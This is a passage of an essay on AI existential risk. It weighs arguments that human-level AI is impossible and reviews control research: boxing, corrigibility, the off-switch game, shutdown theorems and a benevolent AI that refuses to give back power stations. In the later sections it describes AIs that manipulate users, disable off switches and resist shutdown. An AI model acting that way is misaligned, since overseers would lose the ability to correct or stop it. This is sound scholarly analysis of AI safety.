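3. Run the method on examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this often enough to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
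5. Every step is efficient, so this procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may impress people but will behave differently from humans in an enormous number of situations.

Step 5 assumes that no fast procedure, even one that uses random numbers, can solve every problem in NP. Without that assumption, NP-hardness doesn't make a puzzle intractable. Most specialists believe the assumption is true, but a proof of it would also settle the question of P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026 (Quanta Magazine, *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*, December 2026). In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) used a proof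 produced by an AI model to refute two other hardness assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for years. That is weak evidence against the assumption here, because the two problems involved were already tractable and the speed-ups were tiny.

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the examples in AI-by-Learning should come from human behaviour, while those in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, chess players nearly always make legal moves, which rules out most of the patterns that an arbitrary source could produce.

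Guerzhoy shows that without some account of this structure, the proof would also rule out tasks that machines can do. If one replaces human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a well-known collection for testing image recognition, the same mathematics implies that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them. But neural networks were doing this successfully by 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to sort pictures into dark and bright ones by their average brightness, which is trivially easy.

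Requiring Dr. Ingenia's method to learn from any source at all would remove the mismatch. The proof would then work, but it would show only that some simple rules are impossible to learn efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because some puzzles in its family are hard, even though many are easy.

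Van Rooij and colleagues note that people can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper, so human behaviour might still include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps can be added to the training data and make learning easier. If the data leave the steps out, the task may become unnatural. For example, no learner could predict the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key, but no human observer could either, and nobody counts this as a gap in human intelligence.

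Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is feasible, and a better proof that it isn't might still appear. Such a proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone could provide one at present. It would also have to account for the built-in biases of real learning methods, which suit some kinds of data. Image-recognition networks, for example, suit natural photographs.

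A repaired proof would still be about imitating people. Dr. Ingenia's program passes only if it does things that people might do, so a program that always found a better plan than any human being would fail. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, sometimes made moves that no professional would have considered. Van Rooij and colleagues group the two kinds of cognition together as "human(-like or -level)", but their theorem is about human-like cognition. They also argue mainly against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close. They can refute that claim without showing that human-level AI will never arrive, but a sceptic who wants to take the first way out has to show that it never will.

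### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest claim of impossibility. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they claim that nobody will ever engineer a machine with general intelligence even at the level of a crow. They argue that the only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they say no such model of a complex system is possible, so they conclude that human-level AI is impossible too. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps this core argument.

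A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, is something like the weather or the stock market. Simon (2023), a review of their book by a philosopher at the University of Montreal, lists seven features they attribute to such systems. For example, the parts change and take on new functions, a steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and small differences at the start can lead to large ones later. Everyone agrees that such systems are hard to predict, but Landgrebe and Smith hold that predicting them well enough is mathematically impossible, however much computing power people acquire.

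Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, as Yampolskiy does with permanent control over AI. The comparison is ambitious because perpetual motion would violate well-tested laws of physics. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith prove nothing comparable. They show at most that current mathematics is inadequate, and they often refer to known or available models themselves. They anticipate this objection and argue that the missing mathematics would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman thought it would never come. This may be a good reason for pessimism, but it is much less than a proof. Rapaport adds that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes these systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that people can never understand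 them.

Both critics also question whether AI needs such an exact model. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers are nowhere near that reliable, and that a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be a success. Simon similarly points out that people cope with hurricanes by using rough computer models, without predicting them perfectly. If rough models are good enough for people, he argues, a machine can use them too.

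Simon's other objection is that "emulation" could mean either copying a particular system or building another of the same kind. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, the brain's complexity might prevent anyone from making an exact digital copy of a particular person, but human-level AI needs only human-level intelligence. Simon also doubts that complexity is exclusive to living things, since large neural networks show several of the seven features while learning. He ends his review of the book, which is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, by admitting that he is still afraid.

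If Landgrebe and Smith were right about everything, their argument would provide the first way out. They deny that machines can cope with the open, changing world people live in, and a machine that couldn't cope with that world would be unlikely to take it over. This makes their argument more relevant to extinction than Lucas's. But its best-supported claim, that nobody can model a brain exactly, is evidence only against copying brains. The rest assumes that emulation is the only route, and engineers have often matched nature by other means, such as building aircraft with fixed wings and propellers instead of flapping wings.

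Landgrebe and Smith's predictions about language have also held up poorly. They regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and a section of their book argues that conversation machines are "doomed to fail". In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom presumably come to converse with a machine. Popularity does not prove mastery, and Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that these systems still make mistakes no person would. But they argued that the patterns of past conversations would be of little use in new ones, which is now hard to defend.

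### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. This objection does not depend on any theorem. Russell's comparison with chimpanzees answers it but does not address several other arguments in the essay.

One of Kelly's arguments is that all engineering involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs passably but none very well, and he expects a general-purpose mind to lose to specialised ones in the same way. He may be right, but a dangerous machine would have to outperform people, not every specialised machine. It could also use specialised programs when it needed them, as an accountant uses a calculator.

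Kelly also asks why human intelligence should not already be at or near the maximum, given that every other physical quantity has a limit. But his own examples show that human memory is not at the limit. He says that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years and that search engines hold more than any person could remember. He gives no reason to think that people are at the limit in planning or persuasion, and a machine that did the same reasoning as a person, only faster, would already have an advantage.

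Finally, Kelly argues that only something very like living tissue could produce very human-like thought at a practical speed. This is another claim about how closely AI can resemble human thought. He thinks artificial minds will be valuable chiefly because they think differently from people, and he expects them to exceed people "in many dimensions", though no single one will do everything better. A machine that lost to a child at some games but won every negotiation would fit that description.

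*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a more useful account of the same unevenness. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings, and denies that this reduces to a single number. On this view, an AI system may combine superhuman skill with surprising errors, even within one field. Even if everything Kelly says about dimensions is true, we can still ask whether a machine could achieve its goals against human opposition. Unevenness may give people weaknesses to exploit, and it makes a system harder to test, but it does not limit how capable the system can become.

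None of these arguments justifies anything close to the confidence a sceptic needs. In the worked example above, someone relying on the first way out alone had to be 99.995 per cent sure that nobody would ever build superhuman AI. If a reader gives Landgrebe and Smith a generous one-in-five chance of being right, the observer's 1 per cent risk falls to 0.8 per cent, which is still far above one in a million.

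### From "never" to "not soon"

Most people who dismiss the danger say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, not that it is impossible. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, compared such worries to fearing "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell thinks the comparison is misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggests that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

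Russell's asteroid example illustrates the other half of the reply, that a distant danger can require early work if the solution may take a long time. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while nobody knows what human-level AI will look like, and some of the work people do now may turn out to be useless. But the point about timing still holds, and a sceptic who says "not soon" still has to explain how people will control the machines when they come.

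The timing is also much less clear than it was when Ng spoke. The most confident forecasts come from people who run AI laboratories. *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. His standard is demanding, since he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). By "Minimal AGI" he means roughly an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can.

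An outside panel was much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both groups answered on the assumption that AI would reach the milestone this century, so the dates do not show how likely they thought it was that AI would never reach it.

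The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A system could handle most of what an ordinary person does at a desk long before it beat the best lawyers, actuaries and translators at all of their work. The forecasters also differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Laboratory founders see unreleased systems, but they benefit when investors and recruits believe success is near. The panel has less at stake, but it answered in April and May, before some of the year's most striking results.

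Even the slower forecasts do little to support the sceptic's case. Russell's imaginary asteroid was due in 2069, about two decades after the panel's median dates. If the panel is roughly right, many of today's students will still be working when human-level AI arrives.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The results in mathematics are the most impressive. Besides the Riemann hypothesis and the two hardness assumptions, AI systems took on projects that people had avoided because of their size. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In 1961, Lucas had mentioned this theorem as something a machine might provisionally accept without proof. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that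 dozens of agents directed by Axiom staff took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the roughly 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Results in mathematics may overstate AI's broader abilities, however, because a computer can check a proof line by line. A system can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. Ordinary work can rarely be checked so reliably. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic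 reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The score had risen sixteenfold, but AI still fell short on most of the projects, and those that remain may be the hardest.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, set a stricter test using tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

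These faults matter for whether AI reaches human level, because a system that cannot notice when its first draft is weak, as a good employee does, may need supervision even if it knows far more than its supervisor. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, the panel's dates will look more reasonable than Legg's.

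AI had not reached human level in late 2026 by either of the definitions Russell has used. It did not match people in every relevant dimension, and there were jobs it could not quickly learn to do well. But the evidence does not support the claim that AI will never get there. A sceptic who had pointed to the freelance projects in October 2025 as proof of a basic limit would have had to withdraw the argument within about a year. Epoch's results could also soon be out of date, or they could reveal an obstacle that takes decades to overcome, and we cannot tell which from one year's results.

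### Many copies

Even if no AI system ever thinks better than a very able person, people might not be safe. A single brilliant individual can't overpower humanity, but an AI system is software, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that can make many exact copies of itself but never produces anything greater than itself.

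A million copies of an AI as capable as a competent professional would do the work of 4.2 million people, even if each worked only at human speed, because a computer can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40. The copies wouldn't need years of training, because each would start with what the original had learned. They might also share the original's aims, in which case they would avoid the disagreements and betrayals that break up human conspiracies.

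Large teams of AI agents were already at work in 2026. CNN (October 2026), in *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, covered a project in which about 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours. That is nearly 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one full-time employee. Researchers in Copenhagen had already made essentially the same discovery, so the project is better evidence of scale than of originality. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run such agents had more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, though it expected growth to slow.

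Having many AI agents would not guarantee them power. Copies of one system share its blind spots, so a million agents that overrate their own work may all approve the same bad plan. They would have to coordinate, and they would depend on electricity and hardware that people could try to cut off. There are more than eight billion people, and they already control the armies and the power stations. Kelly also argues that thinking is only part of science. Learning how a cell ages requires experiments, which take time no matter how many minds work on the problem.

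Still, organisations regularly do things that none of their members could do alone. No single engineer could have put a man on the moon, but NASA did it with ordinary human brains. A large group of human-level machines could therefore be superhuman in the abilities that decide a conflict, even if no single machine was. Anyone who argues that AI is safe because it will not exceed human level would also have to explain why such machines would stay few, or why they could not work together against people.

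## What would count as a solution to the control problem

A sceptic who cannot show that AI will never reach human level still has the second way out, a working solution to the control problem. To judge whether anyone has one, we need to know what it would have to achieve. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) quotes Bostrom's version of the question: how can the sponsor of a superintelligence project ensure that the machine will "realize the sponsor's goals"? A dictator with a perfectly loyal machine would have solved the problem in this sense, even though everyone else might have lost power for good. Russell's dilemma concerns the broader question of whether people in general can keep power over such machines.

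### Kinds of control

Bostrom divides control methods into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by "boxing" it (cutting it off from the internet and machinery). Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, for instance by giving an early version goals it will keep as it improves itself.

Rudnick illustrates capability control with a parasitic fungus, *Ophiocordyceps*, that infects ants. An infected ant climbs a tree and bites down on a leaf, and the fungus later grows out of its body and infects more ants. Biologists found the fungus in the ant's muscles but not in its brain, which suggests that it moves the ant without changing what the ant wants. So something simple can control something more intelligent. But a superhuman AI, unlike an ant, could study the box that confines it and look for a way out. Boxing also makes an AI less useful. For example,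 an AI cannot run a power grid that it has no access to.

Motivation selection covers several aims that are easy to confuse. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates them with the example of a future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and if they do, it can ignore the request, perhaps by opening a new chat window.

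An obedient chatbot always stops when the user tells it to, but that isn't enough for safety, because it could charm or deceive her into never telling it to. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition they call vigilance: the user asks the system to stop whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it. Even an obedient system with a vigilant user could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If an AI took over a hospital's drug supply and the staff forgot how to manage without it, nobody would dare to switch it off, even if it were perfectly honest and obedient. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt require the system to be cautious, meaning that people can always shut it down without ending up worse off than some neutral starting point.

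They call a system that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and they prove that it does no harm on average. Stopping is harmless because the system is cautious. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant user asks the system to stop, and it obeys. If continuing would be no worse, then continuing is harmless too. The proof is sound, but it relies heavily on the user's vigilance. A user who cannot follow a superhuman plan may not know that she ought to stop it. Wiener had the same worry about the operator and the switch. The definition also permits some manipulation. An AI could manipulate people into giving it more computing power if it also cured cancer and left them better off overall.

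Corrigibility is a broader aim that includes changing an AI's goals as well as stopping it. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 for an AI that tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, and does not try to deceive or manipulate them. Such an AI also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct both it and any systems it creates. Corrigibility is harder to test than shutdown instructability because it depends partly on what the AI is trying to do.

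An AI can also be aligned without being obedient. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown aligned" if it stops whenever stopping is better for people, whether or not anyone has asked. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says, but still stops at the right moments because it has worked out what she values. It serves her interests, though few people would say that she controls it.

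### An AI that serves people well but cannot be stopped

Suppose an AI runs a country's hospitals, farms and power stations. Child deaths have halved, nobody goes hungry, and people may criticise its decisions freely. The government asks it to hand back the power stations. The AI politely refuses because it has calculated, correctly, that the resulting blackouts would kill several hundred people a year. It has copied itself so widely that nobody can switch it off.

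This AI is aligned, but it is neither obedient nor corrigible. The control problem remains unsolved in this country because people have lost power over the AI. Yet they are alive and doing well, and if the AI's aims never change, it will not kill them. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, does not count humanity as destroyed when AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Carlsmith, however, estimates that such a loss of power would very probably be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and unintended. Someone worried about extinction could accept the benevolent AI only if they did not also care about self-government.

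Before the government gives up its off switch, an AI with good aims may look exactly like one that is behaving well only until it no longer has to. Suppose ministers are 95 per cent sure that the AI's aims are good. If they also have a switch that would work nine times out of ten, and the two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.5 per cent. Without the switch, the chance of failure is 5 per cent. Ministers therefore need much stronger evidence about an AI's aims if nobody can stop it than if people can correct it.

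A switch creates its own danger, because an obedient AI is only as safe as the people who give it orders. Russell does not want machines to do whatever anyone says, either. On the podcast of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, he said that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as a parent does once a child is old enough to learn. He also said there that people have to retain control. His technical proposal tries to allow for both such refusals and human control by building machines that accept correction because they care about what people want.

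### The off-switch game

Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. This would replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He considers that model a mistake because people can rarely specify everything they care about. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to stop when somebody shouts "stop", but an uncertain one can treat the shout as evidence that it was about to do something people don't want.

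*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this reasoning as a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know how much a certain act is worth to her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

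Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the act being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she is a perfect judge, she will allow the act when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does not disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch.

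Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the human is a perfect judge. Let *U* be the value of the act to her. Deferring then beats the robot's best alternative by

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0) }.

The first quantity in the brackets is the benefit the robot expects from the cases where the act is good, which is 6 in the example, and the second is the harm it expects from the cases where the act is bad, which is 8. The smaller is 6, the amount by which deferring beats switching off. Neither quantity can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring. It gains as long as it thinks the act could be good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the act is good.

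But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if a driverless car were taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Suppose that the human in the game makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time, and that the robot is 90 per cent confident that the act is worth +10 rather than −20. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot defers, a good act goes ahead only 70 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7. Because acting is worth more, the robot overrides the human.

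| Robot's confidence in +10 | Human's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 60% | 30% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 | Defer |
| 90% | 0% | 7 | 0 | 9 | Defer |
| 90% | 30% | 7 | 0 | 5.7 | Act |

In these examples, the robot overrides the human only when it is confident and she is fallible. At 90 per cent confidence, it would still defer if she erred less than about 18 per cent of the time. Higher stakes also favour deferring. If the bad outcome were −50 instead of −20, deferring would be worth 4.8 and acting only 4, so the robot would defer even to a human who erred 30 per cent of the time. A machine that takes the possibility of disaster into account has more reason to ask first, so the danger is that it will wrongly dismiss that possibility.

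If the robot's beliefs are accurate, overriding the human is good for her, since 7 is more than 5.7. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version of this. When people are not perfectly rational, the best robot infers what they want from their orders, and it does better on average than one that simply follows them. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best ones available. Russell's proposal therefore seems to offer control mainly at the start. A machine that began by deferring to people could gradually become the benevolent AI that would not hand back the power stations.

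Designers cannot avoid this by making the robot extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, because it no longer makes good use of what it knows about its owner. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is worrying if more capable systems have more options.

### Objections to Russell's proposal

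A programmer might make a mistake in the part of the machine meant to learn what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot with a 10 per cent chance of a sign error that makes a loss of 50 look like a large gain. The error does harm only if the human has certain preferences, which she has half the time. The 5 per cent chance of losing 50 amounts to an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the maximum gain of 2 from using the robot. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot expects a large gain whatever she tells it.

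In Carey's example, hard-wiring the robot to shut down on command makes it worth having again, with an average value of 0.9. But the losses return if the robot can take a route on which the switch does not work. Another approach, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls indifference, adjusts the robot's rewards so that it has no incentive to prevent or cause a shutdown. Carey finds that a simple version fails if the robot can gain even a trivial amount by avoiding the switch, for example by putting the switch's parts to another use. He argues that because an off switch is meant for occasions when every other safeguard has failed, it should depend on one small component that engineers can check, not on the machine's whole system of beliefs being correct. This seems right, but such a switch is still of little use if a superhuman machine can avoid it.

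Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a little human error can undo the result. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking an owner who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. That advantage disappears if her answers are wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Errors could arise because the assistant mishears her, or because she is lying, perhaps even to herself.

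Neth accepts that an assistant in this position ought to go ahead, because it is probably right, if its starting beliefs about its owner are reasonable. But researchers turned to machines that are uncertain about human preferences because they could not write those preferences down correctly. Now they have to give the machine the right starting beliefs about them, which is presumably just as hard. I think this is the most serious objection, because it brings back the problem the proposal was meant to avoid. Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy. In their model, a robot that ignores something its owner cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one that considers too many possible concerns is more obedient. Designers can therefore err on the side of including too much, but they still have to include whatever turns out to matter.

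Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn what people prefer. Designers might want a cautious AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an AI may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Even an ordinary maximiser can rationally turn down free information if it is unsure it will update its beliefs correctly, and perfect updating is NP-hard, as is the problem in van Rooij and colleagues' proof. This objection refutes the claim that uncertain machines will always defer, but it gives little indication of how often they would not.

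Differences in knowledge may matter more as AI improves, because a superhuman AI would often know things its overseers did not. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot that knows everything relevant never needs to defer to the human. When the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Simple fixes, such as giving the human more information, can backfire.

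Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove that AI will be beneficial faces a dilemma, because the strong assumptions that yield impressive theorems may only fit machines that nobody ever builds, and weaker assumptions cover more machines but prove little about them. He accepts that uncertain machines might defer nearly all the time, but a single failure could be irreversible. A sceptic who needs only high confidence, not proof, could still use Russell's proposal if there were good evidence that real systems come close to meeting the assumptions. However, Neth notes that nothing in the design of current AI obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these models. For now, the off-switch game is closer to a sketch of a solution than to a working one.

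### Which shutdown problem matters for extinction?

In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Neth quotes, Russell calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control". He reasons that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a precise version: the problem of designing an AI that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition, the problem would be trivial, because an AI that does nothing meets the other two.

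Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that an AI meeting some seemingly innocent conditions will often interfere with its shutdown button, even when it has to give something up to do so. If the problem is as hard as this suggests, anyone who says "we can just switch it off" needs to explain how. But Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the extinction argument needs the more specific claim that it is difficult to design a competent AI that shuts down on request, and does not try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Even if an AI would ignore a shutdown request in order to finish a calculation, it doesn't follow that it would ignore someone who told it that it was about to kill everyone.

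Thorstad argues that existing results do not establish this claim without substantial further assumptions. An AI that cared about human welfare would have a strong reason to stop before a catastrophe, so informal arguments that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on need assumptions about what else the AI values. He also thinks experiments on current models, which have found some resistance to shutdown, are far too limited to support a conclusion about catastrophes.

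In one of Thornley's theorems, an AI can leave its shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely to be pressed. The theorem assumes that the AI's preferences are consistent in certain ways, and that it cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If it expects to do better running than switched off, it will try to stop the button from being pressed. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when he asks, because by then it would rather obey. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request could change its preferences if it cares about what people want. It could also change its beliefs, since an urgent request is a sign that something may be going badly wrong.

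Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár reach a similar conclusion to Thornley's with a different argument. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that would have led to the best performance in training. In a new situation, the sets that favour carrying on may far outnumber those that favour shutting down, so the AI will probably resist shutdown. Thorstad compares this to saying that a person who finds an unattended albino pet snake is as likely to steal it as to walk away, because nobody taught them about albino snakes. People apply what they have learned about theft to new cases, and modern AI systems often generalise in a similar way.

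Thorstad's criticism of this assumption is convincing. His reply to Thornley is weaker, because it depends on the AI either caring about human wishes or believing human warnings. Making AI care about human wishes is much of what alignment is supposed to achieve, and Neth's results suggest that a confident AI may discount a warning if it thinks the person giving it is mistaken. There is also a selection effect, since an AI that is about to cause a catastrophe is not typical and may be doing so because it does not care what happens to people. Telling it to stop would help if the catastrophe were an accident, but might not if the AI intended it.

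Thorstad finds gaps in the proofs that shutdown is hard, but he does not claim to have shown that AI will shut down when it matters. His criticism counts against people who argue that disaster is likely because shutdown is so hard. It does not count against Russell's weak conclusion, which requires only that nobody has shown that people will keep control.

Thorstad also warns that exaggerating the problem can lead to remedies that sacrifice too much performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to get more time. Suppose a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent learns to press it whenever that brings in more coins. An agent trained to have no preference chooses each length about half the time,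 even if the longer game would bring in thousands more coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax. It might be worth accepting to prevent extinction, but a developer in a hurry may be unwilling to accept it.

### Scale, adoption and time

To solve the control problem, a method of control has to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Human approval is a useful safeguard while people can understand what they are approving, but a superhuman AI could propose a new financial system or a new virus-based medicine that no human expert could assess. In the off-switch game, this would raise both the human's error rate and the robot's confidence, a combination that leads the robot to override the human. Success with today's systems is encouraging, but it does not show that the method will work on their successors.

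Every developer whose systems could do irreversible harm also has to adopt the method. Russell is fairly hopeful about agreement on standards, because an early failure would damage whole industries as well as the company responsible. He is less hopeful about enforcement. Even if researchers knew how to build safe AI, someone who wanted to take over the world might remove the safeguards and end up destroying it. Russell sees this as a vastly larger version of the malicious software problem, which nobody has solved. If ten developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of using only controllable systems, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 60 per cent. A high safety tax would make matters worse, since developers who did not use the method would have better products.

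Requiring universal adoption may be too strict. If well-controlled systems were much more powerful than the others, they might contain a rogue AI before it did much harm, as LeCun expects. But people would need some assurance that the well-controlled systems would stay ahead.

Finally, the solution has to last. Russell speaks of retaining power "forever", and Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. They argue that most safety measures pass through something fallible, such as a human overseer, a regulation or a shutdown switch. Each may fail only rarely, but small risks accumulate. Suppose that control has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously in any given year. The chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 years is

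1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent. Over a single century it is just under 10 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent for 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome is no evidence about the next. Suppose instead that the method is either completely sound or has a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of failing, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The risk in the first year is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk over 1,000 years falls to about 43 per cent, because a sound method never fails. The calculation also assumes that people cannot recover from a failure. If an AI escaped and its makers recaptured it, they could carry on and might learn something from the failure.

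The most important reply is that the yearly risk may fall, and small risks do not add up to near-certain disaster if they shrink quickly enough. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that people will use AI to make AI safer, so that safety improves faster than the danger grows. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent and fell by 1 per cent of its value each year, the total risk over 1,000 years would be about 9.5 per cent and would hardly rise after that. If it fell by 10 per cent a year, the total would be only about 1 per cent.

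Cappelen and colleagues answer that progress will be uneven. New capabilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to make them safe, and each time this happens there will be a period of danger. If one such period came every 50 years and carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk over 1,000 years would be about 18 per cent, even if the years in between were perfectly safe. They also doubt that developers would ever settle for AI that was safe enough, because a developer could always trade a little control for much more power. This plausibly describes competition between companies, but it is less clear that it would hold for a thousand years. It assumes that AI keeps gaining dangerous abilities and that no government or group of governments ever stops the race.

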